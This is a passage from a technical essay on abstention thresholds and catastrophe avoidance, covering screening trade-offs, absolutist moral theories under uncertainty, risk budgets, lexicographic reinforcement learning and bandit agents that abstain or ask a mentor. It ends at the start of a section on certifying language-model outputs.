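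For comparison, the modelling study *Five-Year Absolute Risk–Based and Age-Based Breast Cancer Screening in the US* (2026) estimates that screening every two years from age 40 to 74 prevents 6.8 deaths and causes 1,365 false-positive recalls per 1,000 women, or about 200 false positives for each death prevented. This ratio is an average for a whole programme compared with no screening, so it is a poor guide to the value of flagging examinations that barely meet the threshold, but many health systems accept roughly this kind of trade-off.

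The provider's own costs look quite different. If a false positive costs it 1 on average and a missed cancer costs it 10, clearing all 10,000 women without looking at their mammograms would cost 800, because it would miss 80 cancers. The expected-loss threshold costs about 740 and the shortfall threshold about 1,800. A provider that adopted the shortfall threshold would therefore lose more than twice as much in an average year as one that found no cancers at all, in exchange for avoiding much worse years. Clearing everyone costs only slightly more than the cheapest policy, which is a good sign that these costs include little of the harm.

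A more accurate reader would remove much of the burden of false positives. The Dutch radiologists flagged 2.26% of examinations and found 75% of the cancers, with about three false positives for each cancer found. The reconstructed software finds only 28% when it flags a similar share. The choice of criterion would also matter less with a more accurate reader. On the Dutch curve, a ratio of 10 corresponds to flagging somewhat under 1.5% of examinations, and a ratio of 82 to flagging more than 3.3%, the highest rate for which the researchers give figures. The rate for a ratio of 82 could be well above 3.3%, but the radiologists would already have found most of the cancers by that point.

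#### Which providers lose if a regulator sets the threshold

A regulator might require all providers to use the 1.2% threshold that minimises shortfall in screening. A provider's loss from this rule depends on how far its own cost ratio is from 82. This table shows how much higher its expected loss would be than under the threshold it would choose itself, assuming that each provider minimises expected loss. The figures are again from the reconstructed model.

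| Provider's cost of a missed cancer, in false positives | Increase in expected loss under a 1.2% threshold |
|---|---|
| 10 | 143% |
| 36 | 16% |
| 82 | none |
| 162 | 10% |
| 300 | 41% |

The requirement causes the largest losses for providers that pay little for missed cancers relative to false positives, for example where courts award small sums or patients rarely sue. Their patients also have the most to gain from it, because the software would otherwise flag so few of them. Providers with very high liability lose if the rule also forbids a lower threshold, because they would choose one in order to flag more patients. A regulator could avoid that by making 1.2% a maximum.

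The same 1.2% threshold would be hard to defend in diagnosis. Software with a 2.2% threshold flags 71% of diagnostic examinations, so at 1.2% it would flag even more, and the work-up would exclude only the least suspicious cases. Fixing the share flagged at 15.9% would be worse, because that share is very cautious in screening but well below the 36.8% that minimises even the provider's expected loss in diagnosis.

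## Giving catastrophe absolute priority

The mammography thresholds all came from weighing missed cancers against false positives. But many people believe that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong however much good they would do. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, ask how such a prohibition applies when one cannot tell whether an act falls under it. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. He may be trying to kill them, or he may not know they are there. If it is permissible to kill a deliberate attacker but never an innocent person, how sure of his guilt does the shooter have to be?

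Shooting corresponds to deciding, and holding fire to abstaining. But holding fire leaves ten people to die, and the prohibition doesn't count those deaths because it covers only what the shooter does. A lexicographic rule that minimises the chance of catastrophe would count deaths from either choice. This matters whenever the fallback is dangerous, as when a driverless car stops in traffic. The pharmacist's case is simpler, and we assume from here on that calling the doctor removes all risk of a fatal mix-up.

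### Forbidding any risk, certain harm, or something in between

Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* describes a problem with each obvious rule against risking an innocent person's death. If any risk of killing an innocent person is wrong, almost every act is wrong, because almost all acts carry some risk. If an act is wrong only when it is certain to kill an innocent person, the prohibition never applies, because nobody is ever completely certain. A limit in between, such as 10%, avoids both results but allows acts one at a time that it forbids together. For example, two skiers might each threaten a different group and each have a 9% chance of being innocent. Shooting either one is within the limit, but shooting both is not, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 17%. Lee-Stronach's thesis, *Morality Under Risk* (2018), traces versions of this problem to Robert Nozick's 1974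 work on rights.

A lexicographic rule avoids the paralysis because it compares options instead of judging each one alone. If every option carries some risk, it selects the one with the least. But it also requires the pharmacist to call about a prescription even if it has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing the patient.

Her abstention threshold for fatal errors is therefore zero, as it was under Chow's rule when the mean cost was infinite. But if the doctor can take only ten calls a day, a lexicographic pharmacist calls about the ten prescriptions with the highest chance of a fatal error. Under Chow's rule with an infinite mean cost, she couldn't pick out those ten, because every prescription with any chance of a fatal error would have the same infinite expected cost.

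A threshold of zero makes a system abstain more often on high-stakes inputs, but it hardly separates them from other inputs. Classifiers that output probabilities rarely give any label a probability of exactly zero, so the system would abstain on every input that could, on some reading, lead to a death. This would include a scrawled name for a skin cream, because it might possibly be the name of a heart drug.

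A limit for each decision gives her a usable threshold, say one in a million. A national service that filled ten million prescriptions at exactly that limit would expect ten fatal errors, and the chance of at least one would be about 99.995%. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, makes the same point about criminal trials. The paper uses trials rather than the case of an innocent skier who threatens others because many people who oppose punishing the innocent would allow killing the skier. If courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the permitted risk, they would still almost certainly punish someone innocent over millions of trials.

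### A budget for the total risk

The natural repair is to limit the total risk. Huemer objects that each verdict would then depend on all the earlier ones. If the limit covers every jury's decisions, the standard of proof has to rise towards certainty as trials accumulate. If it covers only a jury's own decisions, then under a 5% limit one jury may convict when it is 95% sure, while another has to be 99% sure because it once convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence. A pharmacist would likewise have to consider how much of the allowed risk she or her colleagues had already used.

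An organisation can avoid some of this by planning in advance how to use the limit, and a standard argument about budgets shows what the best plan looks like. For each prescription, let b be the benefit of filling it without a call, which is the cost of the call minus the expected cost of ordinary errors. Let q be the probability that filling it causes a catastrophe. The aim is to make the total of b as large as possible while the total of q stays within a budget. (The chance of at least one catastrophe never exceeds the total of q, and is very close to it when the total is small.)

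Now take a plan that fills one prescription but calls about another with a higher ratio of b to q. Shifting some risk from the first to the second leaves the total risk unchanged and increases the benefit, so that plan was not the best. The best plan fills prescriptions in order of b/q until the budget runs out. If λ is the ratio at which it runs out, the pharmacist should call when

q × λ > b.

This is Chow's rule with a loss of λ for a catastrophe. The argument is exact if risks are divisible, and nearly exact if each risk is small compared with the budget.

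The following example of an invented pharmacy chain shows how the price works. Calls cost more at night because they wake the doctor. The example leaves out ordinary errors.

| Prescriptions | Number a year | Cost of a call | Chance of a fatal error | Benefit per unit of risk | Total risk if all are filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 billion | 0.1% |
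| Heart drug, at night | 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 1 million | 10 million | 0.1% |
| Heart drug, by day | 10,000 | 1 | 1 in 1 million | 1 million | 1% |
| Heart drug, smudged | 100 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1% |

With a budget of 0.3%, the chain fills all the routine and night-time prescriptions and 1,000 of the 10,000 daytime ones, and calls about the rest. The budget runs out among the daytime prescriptions, so the price of a fatal error is 1 million. A budget of 0.15% would raise the price to 10 million and one of 0.05% to 1 billion, but the price becomes infinite only when the budget is zero.

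How much extra caution this produces depends on the cost the chain would otherwise have assigned to a death. If that cost was already 1 million, the 0.3% budget adds no further caution.

The price also depends on the size of the organisation, which has nothing to do with how bad it is for a patient to die. If the chain doubles in size and keeps the 0.3% budget, the routine prescriptions use up 0.2% and the budget runs out among the night-time ones, so the price rises from 1 million to 10 million. At four times the size, it is 1 billion. The shortfall of a year's total had the opposite effect, making the largest organisation the least cautious. If the enlarged chain split into four companies, each with its own 0.3% budget, the price would drop back to 1 million and the combined risk would rise to 1.2%.

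The limit itself remains absolute. Within it, the chain trades the risk of a death against telephone time at a fixed rate, but no benefit can justify exceeding it. If a shortage of doctors made every call 200 times as expensive, a chain with a fixed price of 1 million would fill even the smudged prescriptions, and its total risk would rise to 2.2%. A chain with a risk budget would stay at 0.3%, and its price would rise to 200 million. A firm limit has some value when people are tempted to make exceptions. But someone had to choose 0.3% rather than 0.2% or 1%, and the obvious way to choose is to ask how much benefit a little more risk would bring.

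*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) illustrates the contrast with a route to a target on the far side of an unsafe area. Absolute priority for safety or a risk limit of zero leads to a route around the area, whereas a finite penalty or a risk limit above zero can lead to a shorter route through it.

### Limits for each person

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*, defend probability limits by arguing that the paradox disappears if the prohibition rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each of the two skiers faces a 9% chance of being killed while innocent, and shooting the other one does not strengthen his complaint. Likewise, a patient's complaint about a one-in-a-million risk is no stronger when ten million others face it too.

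Risks to the same person still add up. A patient who collects a heart drug every month for 40 years receives 480 prescriptions, so a lifetime risk limit of one in a million allows a risk of about two in a billion per prescription. Huemer concedes that such cases are less common than risks spread over many people. But the largest catastrophes are always such cases. If one error could kill everyone, every decision puts the same people at risk, so limiting each person's risk means limiting the total risk across all decisions.

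Huemer's main objection concerns risks that fall on people at random. In his example, a soldier in a just war follows a rule that forbids imposing more than a 10% risk of death on any innocent person. He can end the war either by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being a civilian, or by firing a nuclear missile at one of ten cities, chosen at random, and killing a million civilians. The rule forbids the shot but allows the missile, because the missile exposes each civilian to a risk of only 10%.

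A health service that limited each patient's risk of death to one in a million would face a milder version of this problem. It could install software that will kill about ten of its ten million patients, but it could not fill a single prescription that carried a 1.1 in a million risk of death. Such limits can stop an organisation from concentrating risk on a few people, but it needs another way to limit the total number of deaths.

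### Judging each choice by itself

Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, answers the two-skier problem differently. In his view the shooter makes two choices, each right or wrong according to its own risk, and the pair has no further risk to assess. This holds even if a single bullet would hit both skiers, as long as the shooter could have shot either one alone. But if the only options are to shoot both with one bullet or to shoot neither, the shooter faces one choice and the same shot becomes wrong, which Tarsney admits is odd.

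Software makes this oddity a practical problem. If each decision may carry at most a one-in-a-million risk of a death, a pharmacist can make ten million separate decisions at that limit without exceeding it. But if her manager installs a program to make the same decisions, that single choice exceeds the limit because it has a 99.995% chance of leading to at least one death, even though the patients face the same risks.

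Tarsney raises this difficulty for his own side through a series of cases. It seems permissible to take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten. If so, it seems permissible to do this a thousand times with different people, even though the probability that at least one innocent person dies is then 99.996%. It should not matter whether the thousand acts happen over a lifetime or at the press of one button, or whether pressing the button represents a thousand choices or a single choice. Nor should it matter if the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people die, or if their names are known. But the last case is killing ten known people to save 10,000, which an absolutist forbids. Tarsney thinks the least implausible step to reject is the one from a thousand choices to a single choice, but he still calls the argument fairly compelling.

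#### Where a limit could come from

Critics also ask why a limit should be 10% and not 9% or 11%. Tarsney derives a limit from stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. This test requires no averaging, so it works even when some outcomes have infinite value.

In his example, a man has a ticket to a game, worth 20 to him, but may have promised to help a friend paint her house, which is worth 5. Keeping a promise is better than any finite benefit, and breaking one is worse than any finite loss. If the chance that he promised is 50%, the two options compare as follows.

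| Option | Chance of at least 5 | Chance of at least 20 | Chance of keeping a promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Going to the game | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Painting is at least as good in every column, so he should paint. If the chance that he promised is only 49%, the game has a 51% chance of reaching 20 and painting has 49%, so neither option dominates. The limit is therefore 50%, but it falls to 40% if there is a one-in-three chance that his team will lose and spoil the afternoon.

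A limit of 50% would let a judge punish someone who has a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney agrees that this limit looks far too lenient for serious wrongs, and he offers it as a minimum to which absolutists may add stricter principles.

The argument gives an even weaker result for abstention, because the 50% comes from treating a kept promise as infinitely good. A call that prevents a fatal mix-up only leaves the patient as well as before, at a cost of 1. If we value the call that way, filling the prescription has some chance of a better result than calling whenever the error probability is below 100%, so calling never dominates in that range.

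Tarsney adds that general uncertainty about the options' value can bring the limit arbitrarily close to zero. The limit then rises with the cost of the safe option and falls with the seriousness of the wrong. Chow's threshold, c / E[C], changes in the same way.

### Priority without a limit, and weights without priority

Lee-Stronach proves that no rule that judges each act by its own risk alone can meet four conditions at once. The rule must give a verdict on every act, allow some risky acts, forbid some acts that are not certain to do wrong, and give the same verdict on a set of acts whether they are described one by one or together. A rule that compares the available options can meet all four.

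One such rule is lexicographic and puts the expected value of acting rightly first. It avoids the two-skier problem because it sets no limit that two acts could together exceed. But Lee-Stronach acknowledges that under this rule the slightest prospect of acting rightly outweighs any amount of good, so the pharmacist must again call about everything.

His other proposal caps how much good can count when it competes with a wrong. Suppose killing a patient counts as a loss of 1,000 and the benefits on the other side can never count for more than 900. No benefit can then justify an action with more than a 90% chance of killing the patient, but a large enough benefit can justify a smaller risk. A 1 in 10,000 risk counts as a loss of only 0.1, so the pharmacist should take it to avoid a call that counts as a loss of 1. At the small probabilities that matter for abstention, the proposal is the same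 as Chow's rule with an error cost of 1,000.

If the ceiling applies to the combined benefits of a whole policy, the result again depends on how decisions are grouped. For example, ten million prescriptions might each have a 1 in 10 million chance of a fatal error. Filling any one saves 1 at an expected loss of 0.0001. Filling them all has an expected loss of 1,000, which exceeds the 900 cap on benefits.

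Lee-Stronach defends both rules with an idea he finds in Kant, that the good an act does has its full value only if the act is not wrong. He also raises an obvious objection to the ceiling, that a benefit to one person should not count for less because other people benefit too.

Huemer would give up infinite weights altogether. If the reason against an act that is certain to be wrong has weight W, the reason against an act with probability p of being wrong has weight p × W. This is Chow's rule again, with W as the cost of an error. W can be enormous, so that only extreme circumstances justify overriding justice or life. Huemer doubts that any evidence favours absolutism over this moderate view.

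His case seems strong when applied to abstention. A pharmacist who assigns a loss W of 1 billion to a fatal error and a loss of 1 to a phone call will call whenever the chance of a fatal error is above one in a billion. She is almost as careful with heart drugs as an absolutist, but she doesn't have to call about a skin cream with a one-in-a-trillion risk. Because expected losses add up, she also makes the same decisions about ten million prescriptions whether she judges them one at a time or together.

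### Lexicographic rules for learning agents

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms for agents with several rewards in strict order of priority, such as avoiding damage first and finishing a task second.

One family of algorithms estimates how much of each reward every action will eventually bring. The agent keeps the actions whose estimate for the top-priority reward is within a small tolerance τ of the best, then picks the one with the highest estimate for the next reward. Exact ties are rare, so without a tolerance the second reward would hardly ever affect a decision.

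The tolerance τ applies to each decision, so it accumulates, as the pharmacist's does. Skalse and colleagues prove that the agent's eventual loss on the top priority is at most τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor that multiplies a reward's weight for each step into the future. With γ = 0.99, that limit is 100 times the tolerance. To guarantee true lexicographic behaviour, the tolerance must be smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of any two actions, which designers generally cannot know beforehand.

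The other family of algorithms maximises the second reward plus a multiplier times the first, and raises the multiplier whenever the first reward drops too far below the best level already reached. Throughout training, the agent trades the two rewards at a finite rate, and the algorithm searches for a rate high enough to protect the first.

Skalse and colleagues compared their agents with several that maximise reward under a safety constraint, running each algorithm ten times in three simulated tasks. In the simplest task, an agent balances a pole on a cart and should keep the cart inside a safe region. A lexicographic agent from the first family earned the most reward among the safer agents. In the second task, an agent had to reach a goal on a grid with unsafe squares, with a 10% chance at each step of moving in a random direction. The same kind of lexicographic agent was the safest there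 but earned no reward. Lexicographic agents from the second family were about as safe as most of the constrained ones and earned more.

The third task was to drive a car through a busy intersection. Every algorithm had about as many collisions as a car that acted at random, yet the agents still learned to earn more reward for reaching their destination. Skalse and colleagues count this as failing gracefully, but it is worrying in a safety rule. An agent that has not learned how to avoid collisions estimates that its options are about equally dangerous, so it pursues the lower priority instead of abstaining. The algorithms also do not guarantee safety during training. The proof for the first family requires the agent to try every action, including the dangerous ones, infinitely often in every situation.

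#### The axiom that absolute priority gives up

Shakerinava and colleagues ask what someone must believe to want such an agent. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms acts as if they were maximising the expected value of a single number. Completeness means that any two options can be compared. Transitivity means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Independence means that mixing the same third option into two options, with the same probability, does not change which is better. Continuity means that if one option ranks between a better and a worse one, some gamble between the better and the worse is exactly as good as the middle option.

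Giving catastrophe absolute priority means rejecting the continuity axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* states a version of this axiom for permissibility, which says that a wrong option stays wrong if the probabilities change very slightly. When the pharmacist has no chance of misreading a name, calling the doctor is a waste. Continuity implies that calling is still a waste at some tiny chance of a fatal error, so accepting it amounts to assuming that her abstention threshold is above zero.

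Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that a person who drops continuity and keeps the other three axioms still maximises expected value, but the value is a list of numbers compared in order of priority. Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom they call Safety First, under which any chance of an unsafe outcome makes an option worse than every safe one. They keep continuity for choices among safe outcomes. Two numbers are then enough to rank options: the probability of a safe outcome and, to break ties, the expected value if the outcome is safe.

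Because lexicographic rewards keep independence, an agent that has them always has, under mild conditions, a policy that involves no randomness and is best from every starting point. Risk budgets violate both independence and continuity. The best policy under a budget may depend on where the agent is likely to start and may have to treat identical cases differently, as the pharmacy chain did when it filled 1,000 of its 10,000 daytime prescriptions.

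Strict priority is therefore the more coherent of the two, but Shakerinava and colleagues recommend it only where goals really cannot be traded off, which they accept may be uncommon. Their Safety First model also treats all catastrophes as equally bad and assigns no value to anything that happens after one. Those assumptions suit the end of humanity better than a fatal prescription error. Under this model, a pharmacist whose error has killed one patient would have no reason to be careful with the others. She could avoid this problem by giving first priority to the expected number of deaths instead of the chance of at least one, as their more general theorem allows.

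## A learning agent whose losses have no limit

The lexicographic agents of Skalse and colleagues had to try dangerous actions many times to learn about them. Most learning algorithms work this way, which is reasonable only if later gains can make up for early mistakes. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent that can't count on making up for its mistakes, because the loss from a single one has no limit.

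The model is a contextual bandit, in which an agent repeatedly receives an input, picks an action, and sees the reward for that action only. The agent can abstain, which always earns 0, or follow a policy it already has, which earns at most 1 on average but may lose without limit. For example, software might read prescriptions and either fill them or leave them to the pharmacist. If it leaves one to the pharmacist, it never learns whether its reading was right.

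Each input is a point in n-dimensional space, and its distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is. Acting earns a positive reward at the origin. Elsewhere, the agent can assume only that the average reward for acting differs by at most L × d between two inputs a distance d apart, where L is the smoothness constant. Inputs arrive independently from a fixed but unknown distribution, and the rewards the agent sees include thin-tailed random noise.

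The agent tries to minimise its expected regret, which is the reward it misses by not making the better choice on every input. If a correct answer earns 1 and an error earns 1 − C, acting earns 1 − p × E[C] on average, so the better choice is to abstain when p × E[C] > 1, which is Chow's rule with c = 1. Regret is therefore the reward the agent misses because it doesn't yet know enough to follow Chow's rule. Learning succeeds if regret grows more slowly than the number of decisions T, so that the average regret per decision falls to zero.

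### One incautious action

Ordinary bandit algorithms begin by trying every action at least once. To show how badly this can go, Liaw and Plaut suppose that acting on an input at distance d earns 1 − L × d, and that the inputs' mean distance is infinite, as it is for a power law with a tail exponent of 1 or less. An agent that acts on its first input, whatever that input is, then has an expected regret of at least

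L × (mean distance) − 1,

which is infinite. The same holds if the agent acts only with some fixed probability, or if it abstains a fixed number of times before its first attempt. Its mistake is to ignore how unfamiliar the input is.

The average loss on any particular input is still finite. With L = 1, the agent loses 4 by acting at distance 5 and 99 by acting at distance 100. The mean is infinite only when taken over all inputs. If Chow's rule used that mean as a single error cost, its threshold would be zero and the agent would never act. With each input's own cost instead, the agent would act on every input closer than 1/L.

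### When every input is unfamiliar

Caution can't always protect the agent. Suppose it will make T decisions and every input lies at distance T from the origin. In one world the policy works everywhere and acting earns 1, while in another, acting on these inputs earns 1 − L × T. Both worlds satisfy the smoothness assumption, and the agent has no evidence about which one it is in until it acts.

Let q be the probability that it ever acts. This probability is the same in both worlds, because the two look identical until the first action. In the harmful world the expected regret is at least q × (L × T − 1), and in the good world it is at least (1 − q) × T. If L = 1 and T = 1,000, these are 999q and 1,000(1 − q), and no choice of q brings both below about 500. Both figures grow in proportion to T, so no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly. (The proof in the paper averages over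 the two worlds. Its last line multiplies the bound by a factor that could be zero, but the conclusion follows without that factor, since an average is never less than the smaller of its parts.)

The example depends on inputs that move further away as T increases. This can't happen with a fixed distribution, and an agent can then learn if it explores carefully enough.

### A trusted region

The algorithm that Liaw and Plaut propose has five steps.

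1. Draw a ball of radius ln T around the origin and cover it with small cubes whose sides have length T^(−1/(n+2)).
2. If a new input falls outside these cubes, abstain.
3. If it falls in a cube, take the average reward from past actions in that cube and add two margins, one for noise and one for how much the reward can vary within the cube.
4. If the total is below zero, abstain. The agent will then abstain in that cube for good, because it collects no more rewards there that could change the average.
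5. Otherwise act, and update the average.

For 500,000 decisions in one dimension, the radius is 13.1 and the region has about 2,100 cubes, which are short intervals here. If L = 1, smoothness guarantees that acting inside the region never loses much more than 13 on average, so the radius limits how large a loss the agent will risk to learn. Squaring the number of decisions only doubles the radius.

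Inside the region, the agent keeps acting in every cube until the evidence shows that acting there does harm. It rules out the worst cubes fastest. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the noise margin uses a standard constant, the agent almost certainly needs no more than 5 actions to rule out a cube where acting loses 10 on average, for a total loss of about 50. It may need about 440 actions to rule out a cube where acting loses 1 on average, so the total loss there can be nearly nine times as large.

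### How fast the regret grows

Liaw and Plaut prove that the expected regret is at most of the order of

(L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(distance ≥ ln T),

where σ measures the spread of the noise.

The first term is the reward lost while learning inside the trusted region. Smaller cubes separate good inputs from bad ones more precisely but give the agent more cubes to learn about, and the side length in step 1 balances these two effects. The second term is the expected number of inputs outside the region, where the agent abstains and gives up a reward of at most 1 per input.

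For any fixed distribution, the probability in the second term falls to zero as T grows, so the average regret does too. The speed of the fall depends on the tail of the distances. This table shows the share of inputs outside the region.

| Probability of a distance above r | Share outside, 1 million decisions | Share outside, 1 trillion decisions |
|---|---|---|
| e^(−r²/2), as for a bell curve | practically none | practically none |
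| e^(−r/2), exponential | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Power law, a = 2 | 0.52% | 0.13% |
| Power law, a = 1 | 7.2% | 3.6% |
| Power law, a = 0.5 | 27% | 19% |

The second term is the square root of T when the tail is exponential, but T/(ln T)^a when the tail is a power law. The latter is almost proportional to T, so an agent with a = 0.5 still abstains on a fifth of its inputs after a trillion decisions. A designer who knows that the tail is a power law can let the radius grow as a small power of T instead of ln T. This eventually reduces the abstentions, but it exposes the agent to larger losses while it learns.

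The first term is a bigger obstacle when inputs have many dimensions. An agent that always abstains has a regret of at most T, so the bound is useful only when it is below T. If we set all the constants to 1, the bound falls below T after about 24 million decisions in one dimension and about 10^390 in ten. An image of a prescription has thousands of dimensions. Liaw and Plaut note that this weakness is standard for bandit methods that rely only on smoothness, and that their bound is most meaningful in low dimensions. They suggest that the agent could learn faster by sharing evidence between neighbouring cubes and by extending the trusted region around cubes where acting has proved safe.

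### Simulations

The bound is pessimistic, at least in one dimension. Liaw and Plaut simulated up to 500,000 decisions with inputs drawn from either a normal distribution with a variance of 5 or a Cauchy distribution, which has a power-law tail with a = 1 and so an infinite mean distance from the origin. The reward for acting was either 1 everywhere or 1 minus the input's distance from the origin. They compared their algorithm with always acting, always abstaining, and Lipschitz UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm that also divides the inputs into intervals but explores without regard to distance. They ran each ten times.

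When acting always earned 1, both learning algorithms did well and always abstaining did worst. The cautious agent still gives up about 24,000 of a possible 500,000, because it abstains outside a radius of 13.1, where about 4.8% of Cauchy inputs fall.

When the reward fell with distance from the origin, acting was worthwhile only within a distance of 1. Both algorithms learned this from normally distributed inputs, which almost never fall far enough away to do serious damage. With Cauchy inputs, Lipschitz UCB1 did extremely badly, while the cautious algorithm kept its regret low. In a typical run of 500,000 Cauchy inputs, the furthest is about 460,000 from the origin. Acting on that one input would lose nearly as much as 500,000 perfect decisions could earn in the more favourable setting.

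Liaw and Plaut offer these simple, one-dimensional simulations as illustrations. They did not test against another algorithm designed to avoid large losses, because they found none that fitted the same problem. The results do show that the advantage of caution came from the combination of a heavy tail and a policy that failed far from the origin. With either alone, the standard algorithm was good enough.

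### Asking a mentor

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025), the agent at each step either picks an action itself or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Asking helps the agent both avoid an error and learn, just as a pharmacist who phones the doctor avoids an error and learns what the prescription said.

The agent aims to get through all T decisions without a catastrophe. Its chance of doing so is the product of the probabilities of avoiding catastrophe at each step, given that none has happened so far. A low average risk is therefore not enough, just as a limit on each prescription's risk was not. Plaut and colleagues define regret as the logarithm of the mentor's product minus the logarithm of the agent's, and they want total regret, not just average regret per decision, to fall to zero as T grows. This objective is a lexicographic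 rule with only a first priority, avoiding catastrophe. It does not penalize asking questions, which the researchers count separately.

The agent never observes how risky an action was, so it learns only from the mentor's answers. To apply them to new inputs, it needs a smoothness assumption, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. Suppose the agent takes the mentor's action for one input and uses it on another input at distance d. The chance of avoiding catastrophe then differs by at most L × d from the chance under the mentor's action for the second input. For instance, if the mentor can safely dismiss a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, the agent can probably dismiss a similar 3.1 mm spot.

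Plaut and colleagues prove that smoothness and a mentor are not enough by themselves. In the worst case, an agent whose number of questions grows more slowly than T is almost certain to cause a catastrophe as T increases, even if the mentor never would. In their construction, inputs lie between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into many sections. A coin toss decides which of two actions is safe in each section, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another. Smoothness makes each wrong action only slightly dangerous, but the agent takes so many of them that the danger adds up.

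Suppose the agent makes a million decisions and asks 1,000 questions, with L = 1 and about 32,000 sections. It asks no questions in at least 97% of the sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. Wrong actions carry an average catastrophe risk of about 1 in 126,000 each. The agent takes roughly 485,000 of these actions, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about 2%.

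The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are never catastrophic. The formal condition is a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension with inputs that are not too concentrated. Both dimensions measure how flexible a class of policies is. The algorithm then follows a standard learning method, which favours the policies that have agreed with the mentor most often, and asks the mentor occasional questions at random to keep learning. It also asks whenever the mentor has not already given the agent's intended answer for a close enough input. This distance check keeps each mistake from being very dangerous, while the standard method keeps mistakes rare.

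Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). In one dimension, this means the agent asks about 10% of the time over a million decisions and 1% over a trillion. In ten dimensions, the figures are 72% and 52%. The agent becomes self-sufficient in both cases, but in ten dimensions the number of decisions has to grow by a factor of about 4 trillion to halve the rate of asking.

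As the number of decisions T grows, the agent without a mentor becomes bolder, because its trusted region expands and it has more time to recover from a loss. The agent with a mentor becomes more cautious, because each extra decision is another chance of a catastrophe it cannot undo. In one dimension, the distance at which it asks for help shrinks from 0.0001 for a million decisions to 0.00000001 for a trillion.

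Plaut and colleagues left open whether a similar agent could also earn high rewards when its actions determine which situations it meets later and some of them are traps. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), shows that it can. The agent's regret compared with the mentor and the number of questions it asks both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which is again close to T in high dimensions. The proof requires exact distances between situations. In practice, the agent would have to reliably detect when an input is unlike anything it has seen before, which Plaut and colleagues describe as a major open problem.

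### Unfamiliar inputs and high-stakes inputs

The agent that Liaw and Plaut study would follow Chow's rule if it knew the average reward for acting on each input. It uses no tail measure and gives no priority to avoiding catastrophe. It abstains outside the trusted region because it doesn't know that reward, losses there could be enormous, and smoothness puts no useful limit on them. Compared with Chow's rule under full knowledge, the extra abstentions outside the region are at most the shares in the table above, such as 7.2% for a power law with a = 1 and a million decisions.

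These extra abstentions occur on unfamiliar inputs, whatever the stakes. If the handwriting on a skin cream prescription is far from anything the software has seen, the software abstains even though an error could cause a loss of at most 10, because it measures distance and has no information about the drug. A designer who knew the maximum loss from each kind of error could let the software attempt skin cream prescriptions at any distance and apply the trusted region only to heart drugs.

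A familiar high-stakes input gets no such protection. Suppose one kind of heart prescription falls in a single cube inside the trusted region. A correct reading earns 1, but one reading in 200 is wrong and loses 1,000, so acting loses about 4 on average. Chow's rule would have the software abstain if it knew these figures. The learning agent must estimate them from noisy rewards, and its noise parameter σ must be about 306 to allow for such rare, large losses. This makes the noise margin so wide that even if all 500,000 prescriptions fell in this cube, the agent would almost certainly never rule out acting there. If 5,000 of them did, it would fill all 5,000 and make about 25 of these errors. The agent therefore abstains less on familiar inputs with rare, severe errors than Chow's rule would with the correct figures.

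The protection also fails when the smoothness condition does not hold. Two drug names that differ by one letter may look almost identical as images, yet confusing them could be fatal. The software needs to represent prescriptions so that such pairs are far apart, and building that representation requires much of the knowledge about stakes that the method was meant to avoid needing.

Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that their algorithm must be given L and σ in advance. If the designer sets L too low, the margin in step 3 is too small, and the agent may permanently give up on cubes where acting would have been beneficial. If L is set too high, the agent keeps acting for longer in cubes where acting does harm. The radius is ln T whatever the value of L, so if L is really 100, acting inside a radius of 13 can lose about 1,300 on average. The algorithm by Plaut and colleagues doesn't require L, because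 it only compares distances. Liaw and Plaut's guarantee also assumes that inputs keep coming from the same distribution, which may not hold for a system in use for years.

Liaw and Plaut also point out that in their model, every error can be made up for over a long enough time horizon. A loss of 1,000 ruins a run of 1,000 decisions but hardly matters in a run of a billion. So a single program that makes a trillion decisions may explore out to a radius of 27.6, while a million separate programs that make a million decisions each stop at 13.8, even though they serve the same number of patients in total. This makes sense when later gains can offset a loss, but later correct readings don't help a patient who has died from a misread prescription. Liaw and Plaut suggest modelling such errors as traps that the agent can never leave, as the follow-up with a mentor does.

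## Certifying a language model's worst outputs from limited data

The learning agents in the last section found out where acting was safe by acting or by asking a mentor. A developer can instead test a finished system on examples held out from training, then set a cut-off strict enough to keep the expected shortfall of harm below a target. But the worst outputs are the rarest, so the test examples include few of them.

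### Calibrating a cut-off

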